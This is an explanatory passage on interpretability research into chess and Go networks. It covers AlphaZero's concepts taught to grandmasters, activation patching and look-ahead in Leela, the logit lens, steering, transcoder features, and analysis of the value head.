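The first filter tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. Before training, this version chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It was trained on some of these positions and tested on the others. A control copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

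The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the first set than from the second. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

The novelty filter shows only that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The difference could come from the kinds of positions AlphaZero reaches, even if grandmasters understand those positions well. Schut and colleagues also counted how many independent directions the activations covered, as a rough measure of the number of concepts. In the last shared layer, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In two layers of the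 value head, the numbers were nearly the same (64 for both, and 88 against 86). They therefore looked for new concepts in the last shared layer and in the policy head. Their results are more about how AlphaZero chooses moves than about how it computes a score.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint names the players but reports their results anonymously. Each player studied three or four concepts that no other player studied, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. Without being told what the concepts were, the players first solved puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

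| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published paper gives player 4's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than 15.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3 at once. The pawn move matters because White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and White would be lost if the pawn on h6 did not leave Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn there, White is better. Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues consider its combination with a long-term queen sacrifice new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles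 on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, because gains on 8 concepts and losses on 2 can't add up to 11 puzzles with less variation than that. The overall gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. It is weaker still for individual players. Player 4, for example, solved only one more puzzle.

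The gain also does not prove that the players learned these particular concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may have just started looking for quiet, unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think it is less likely to affect players who routinely look for such moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the puzzles were split randomly between the two rounds and there were so few for each concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a different but equally strong move counted as wrong.

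Unlike the test with the student program, the test with the grandmasters had no control for general improvement. A control group could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then try the same final puzzles. If its members improved just as much, the gain could not be attributed to the concepts. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed. They couldn't share AlphaZero, but they published the puzzles, so others can run that experiment and check AlphaZero's solutions with a current engine.

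## Tracing the computation inside the network

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. Researchers find out what it does use by changing activations partway through the calculation and measuring how the output changes, or by following a decision from layer to layer. Most of this work is on Leela's transformers, because their activations stay tied to individual squares, and most of it explains the policy head's move output rather than the value head's score.

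### Activation patching

In one puzzle from the study by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black has to capture it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A change on h6, between h4 and Black's king, could spoil the mate. Activation patching uses the original and changed boards to locate where the network stores the information it uses.

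The researchers run the network on both boards and store the activations. They then rerun it on the original board, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed board. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the move depended on that square's activations in that layer.

These studies number Leela's 15 layers from 0 to 14. In this puzzle, patching in an early layer has the largest effect at h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, although the rook won't arrive there until White's next turn. In the late layers the effect moves to g6, where the knight lands.

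The result depends on how the researchers change the board. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected which move Leela's T82 network chose but hardly affected a weaker Leela network. These changes probably matter only for a network that handles the tactic better than the weaker one.

### Later moves in Leela's activations

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both sides. They removed the puzzles the weaker network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve those. They also removed the puzzles T82 got wrong, because in those they wouldn't have known which line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

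They measured each effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 - p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the winning side's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they patched the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the changed square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

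One of T82's 360 attention heads, L12H12, often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one, from h4 to g6 in the example. When the researchers set the single attention number linking those two squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 attention numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook.

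Finally, they trained a probe to predict the winning side's next move from T82's activations, and the probe was right 92% of the time. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that T82 represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one.

The evidence covers difficult tactics that T82 solves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their selection of puzzles also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The squares of the opponent's replies were not similarly important. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that these replies were usually obvious. The network therefore uses part of a winning line, which is less than searching through alternatives for both sides.

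Diogo Cruz's 2025 paper *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended this work. Cruz found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and represents more than one possible line, though this varies greatly from position to position. Cruz also identified more attention heads that seemed to take part in look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues tested four of them on other puzzles, two behaved like L12H12 and two had no visible effect.

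### The logit lens

The logit lens shows which move a network would choose if its calculation stopped at a middle layer. (Logits are the raw scores that the policy head converts into probabilities.) Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to T82's policy head.

In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice on c8 forces checkmate, while capturing on a7 with the queen loses. The table shows the probabilities of the two moves.

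| Read after | Queen takes c8 (wins) | Queen takes a7 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 72.8% | 3.5% |
| Layer 8 | 30.3% | 6.8% |
| Layer 12 | 61.5% | 12.4% |
| Layer 13 | 54.1% | 23.1% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 28.7% | 63.7% |

The winning move leads from layer 3 to layer 13, and the last layer replaces it with a losing one.

The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so its output for a middle layer might have been meaningless. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament in which each player chose moves using the policy head's output for a different layer. The ratings rose from 351 for the input to 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The middle layers therefore give meaningful but weak choices. They rank the moves in an order almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, so they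 don't contain an early version of the final answer. The lens also can't reveal information that a middle layer stores in a form the policy head doesn't read.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first in some middle layer but not in the final output. They selected difficult puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept only those where T82 gave each of the winning side's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solved. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but the experiments below cover only T82.

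The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3%, T82 instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

A middle layer might have ranked the right move first by luck or from a simple habit such as preferring captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments. Patching the square of the later move again had an unusually large effect. A probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Zeroing the same attention number in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

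By the researchers' definition, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, but it is less certain whether the middle layers needed look-ahead to find the solution. In 2,068 of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first in layer 13. Setting the one number in L12H12 to zero displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the researchers deleted all the head's other numbers. When they also set the corresponding number in another head to zero, the figure rose to 44.4%. These percentages are minimums because the information can travel by other routes, but some of the middle-layer solutions could still come from simpler patterns.

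### Steering against safe play

To find out why the last layer rejects these moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favours moves that raise the value of a concept from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation. They calculated how much each legal move changes the concept's value, then averaged the changes, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, the average is 0.7 × 20 - 0.3 × 10 = 11 centipawns. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

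This is only a correlation, so the researchers also steered the network. For each concept, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the full network's preference for it. They then shifted the activations of all 64 squares along that direction or against it:

h' = h + α × (average length of h) × v.

Here h is the vector of activations for a square, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the change. The most effective change, with α = -0.5 in layer 13, made T82 less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It shifted the activations by half the length of a typical h.

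On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 solved 88.6% without steering and about 92.5% with it. Steering fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. The researchers chose the steering setting using this set, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out 53 that were in both sets. With steering, T82 solved 71.7% of the remaining forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

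These results support the idea that a preference for safe play suppresses the winning moves, but the steering might simply make the network favour captures and checks. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well each concept distinguishes such moves from others. Concepts that distinguished them well also tended to steer well, but three of the four safety concepts steered better than this could explain. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better than expected. How the network implements the preference is still unknown.

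The gain on puzzles also doesn't mean that steering would improve T82 in ordinary games. The correct move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice that would be bad in most positions, and even on the puzzles, steering made 129 correct answers wrong.

### What search does with these puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had rewarded the safe move, which would explain T82's choice, by running Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The policy head learns to match each move's share of visits, so training on these positions would have taught it the solution. The positions were probably too rare in the training games for T82 to learn it.

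The output of layer 13 was closer than the final output to the search's result 77.5% of the time in the forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of the time in the solved puzzles. The last layer therefore usually improves the choice, and removing it would do more harm than good when Leela plays without search.

With search, Leela soon finds the forgotten moves again. The table shows how often it played the solution's first move when the search used the policy from the last layer or from layer 13. In both cases, the value head used the full network.

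| Nodes | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the last layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy from layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The first entry is zero by definition, because a forgotten puzzle is one where the policy's first choice is wrong. The errors therefore matter most when Leela has little time or plays without search.

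### Transcoders

A single activation usually has no clear meaning, because a network mixes many pieces of information in the same numbers. A transcoder imitates one part of a layer with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It works in two steps:

z = the K largest entries of (W₁x + b₁), with all others set to zero

y = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the input to that part of the layer, z lists the features' activations, and y is the transcoder's estimate of the output. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring y close to the real output.

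Suppose only two features are active on h7, "enemy pawn" with activation 1 and "my queen can give check here" with activation 2. If the first contributes [0, 3] per unit and the second [1, 0], and b₂ is zero, the transcoder's output is [2, 3]. If the layer's real output is [2.2, 2.7], the difference is the reconstruction error, the part of the calculation that the features don't capture. Researchers choose the feature names themselves, by looking at the positions that activate each feature.

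Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied this to all 15 layers of Leela's BT4 network. They used transcoders for the parts that process each square separately and a similar method, called Lorsa, for attention. Each part got 16,384 features, with 30 active on any square, making almost half a million features in total. They trained both on data from about 12.5 million Lichess positions.

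To test the feature names, they wrote a rule for each selected feature, such as "active on squares with an enemy knight". Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active. Recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
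| Destination of the most likely move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Starting square of the most likely move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Squares an enemy rook covers along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

Features for simple facts match their rules almost perfectly, but features for tactics match much less well. A feature with 10% recall is inactive in nine out of ten cases its name should cover. Lin and colleagues think the network often divides a concept among several features, each covering a narrower case than the rule. If so, the features' short names are too broad. Anyone who used the mate-threat feature to check whether BT4 had detected a threat would usually get the wrong answer.

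Three chess players also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own individual activations 2.05, so the features are much easier to interpret than the activations they replace.

### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues used the features to examine a position where White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4's policy head gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture.

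They first checked whether the network uses the facts that make the mate work, such as the support White's bishop on d3 gives the queen on h7. Three attention features in different layers carry this information from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut that connection in all three, the probability of the mate fell to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, but that goes beyond deleting the features, so it may produce activations that no real position would. They also copied the activation of an enemy-rook feature from g7 to h7, as if Black's rook defended the pawn there. The probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, as it should if the pawn were defended.

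To explain why BT4 preferred another move to the checkmate, Lin and colleagues looked at White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised BT4's probability for the mating move to 91.7%, and deleting the feature that detects a pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. They conclude that the pawn makes the network treat its defence as secure and choose a cautious move.

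The tests leave most of this explanation unconfirmed. Deleting the pawn feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn, so it shows that the pawn matters but not why. The researchers also changed two later features that should link the pawn to the choice of move. Changing one raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points and changing the other lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points, compared with the effect of about 62 points they were trying to explain.

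The example is also unusual because BT4's policy head solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so an explanation of this failure may not apply to its other mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe four more positions, but they selected those too.

The features also leave out part of the calculation. In every part of the network, they account for more than 60% of the variation in the output, with a typical error of less than 30% of the output's size. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers. A diagram of the active features can therefore omit a step that no feature captured. The interventions still measure real effects, because the researchers changed activations in BT4 rather than in the imitation.

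To avoid relying on selected examples, Lin and colleagues took many positions and listed the 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves. Only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both, and only 1.6% did when the network strongly preferred one move. BT4 therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely separately. In deeper layers, more of the influential features are on the squares where a move starts and ends, which are the squares the policy head reads.

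### A network that imitates people

Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two of the eight layers of Maia-3, their network for predicting human moves. They published names for the first 20 features of each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so the first 20 are a fairer sample than a selection of the clearest ones.

Many of the names describe something specific, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. But the researchers marked at least six of the 40 features "not interpretable", and some of the named ones combine unrelated things, such as one that responds to either queenside castling or tension between pawns on f6 and g7. The names come from the positions that activate each feature most, and the researchers report no precision, recall or interventions for them.

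Maia-3 receives the players' ratings as part of its input, so a researcher can make it imitate stronger or weaker players without changing its weights. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) used this to test whether the same attention heads matter at every level. Litman deleted each of the 128 heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The average layer number, weighted by these changes, gives the depth at which the calculation is centred. If deleting heads in layer 2 changes the logit by 3 in total and deleting heads in layer 6 changes it by 1, the centre is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

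As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre moved deeper for every type of move. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, it moved 0.88 layers deeper. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700.

Moves that give away a piece became less likely as the rating rose, but their centre also moved deeper, so the shift doesn't simply reflect growing confidence in good moves. The shift was similar for mates in one, two and three, so it didn't grow with puzzle difficulty.

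An explanation of which heads produce a move can therefore be right at one rating and wrong at another, even though the weights are the same. Litman measured only move logits, so the study doesn't show whether this also applies to Maia-3's predictions of a game's result. The experiments used the 23-million-weight version of Maia-3.

### Ladders in Go

ELF's network never fully learned ladders, the diagonal chases that a single distant stone can decide. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du changed activations in Leela Zero's network one component at a time and traced its evaluation of ladders to a very small number of components. This shows that the same kind of intervention also works on convolutional networks. The result explains only one local tactic, though, and a Go network's score depends on the whole board.

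### What researchers have found about the value head

Jenner and colleagues repeated their look-ahead analysis for T82's value output and found that the results also apply there, so later moves influence the score in these puzzles as well as the choice of move. They think this is because the value and move-selection heads use the same 15 layers.

Two of the features that Lin and colleagues found in BT4's last layer track the network's value output, v. One should be active on every square when v is above 0.8, and the other when v is below -0.8.

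| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| High value (v above 0.8) | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value (v below -0.8) | 83.1% | 77.7% |

These features show that the network has nearly reached a winning or losing score, but not what in the position led to it. Lin and colleagues measured only how features affect move probabilities, so they didn't test whether these two features influence the value head. Du found that Leela Zero stores information about a position's value in checkerboard patterns across the board, but this doesn't explain why the network assigns that value either.

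In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, T82's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move T82 chose. Like the policy head, the value head doesn't detect the win until the correct move is on the board. The average winning chance it gives rises from 21.6% before that move to 75.6% after it.

The earlier consistency check, which weights the score after each move by the move's probability, explains the low first figure. The policy head gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the average winning chance after that move, weighted by those probabilities, is 75.7%. The correct move therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points and all the other moves together contribute 10.2, for a total of 23.0%. The table compares this calculation with the value head's direct output.

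| Puzzles | Source of the score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Value head before the move | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Forgotten | Weighted average after each move | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved | Value head before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved | Weighted average after each move | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

The agreement holds on average but can fail in individual positions. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on c8, the value head gave a 12.3% chance of winning before the move, 100% after the sacrifice and 0.3% after the capture on a7. The weighted average is about 29%, more than twice the 12.3% given before the move.

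The value head's score can be wrong even when it agrees with the policy head. The value head learns from games in which both players search, and Leela's self-play search prefers the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. A good forecast of those games should therefore be close to the 75.6% that the value head gives one move later. Its actual score of 21.6% is much too low, even as a prediction of Leela's own results. Trying each move and scoring the resulting position would expose most of these errors.

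None of these studies traces one of the more persistent scoring errors, such as a high score for the attacker against a fortress that holds, to the activations behind it. A researcher could take two nearly identical positions, one with an intact fortress and one where the attacker can break through, and patch activations between them. The squares and layers where patching changes the value head's output most would show where the network distinguishes the two positions. If the network gives both the same high score, the researcher could use a probe to test whether any layer distinguishes them.
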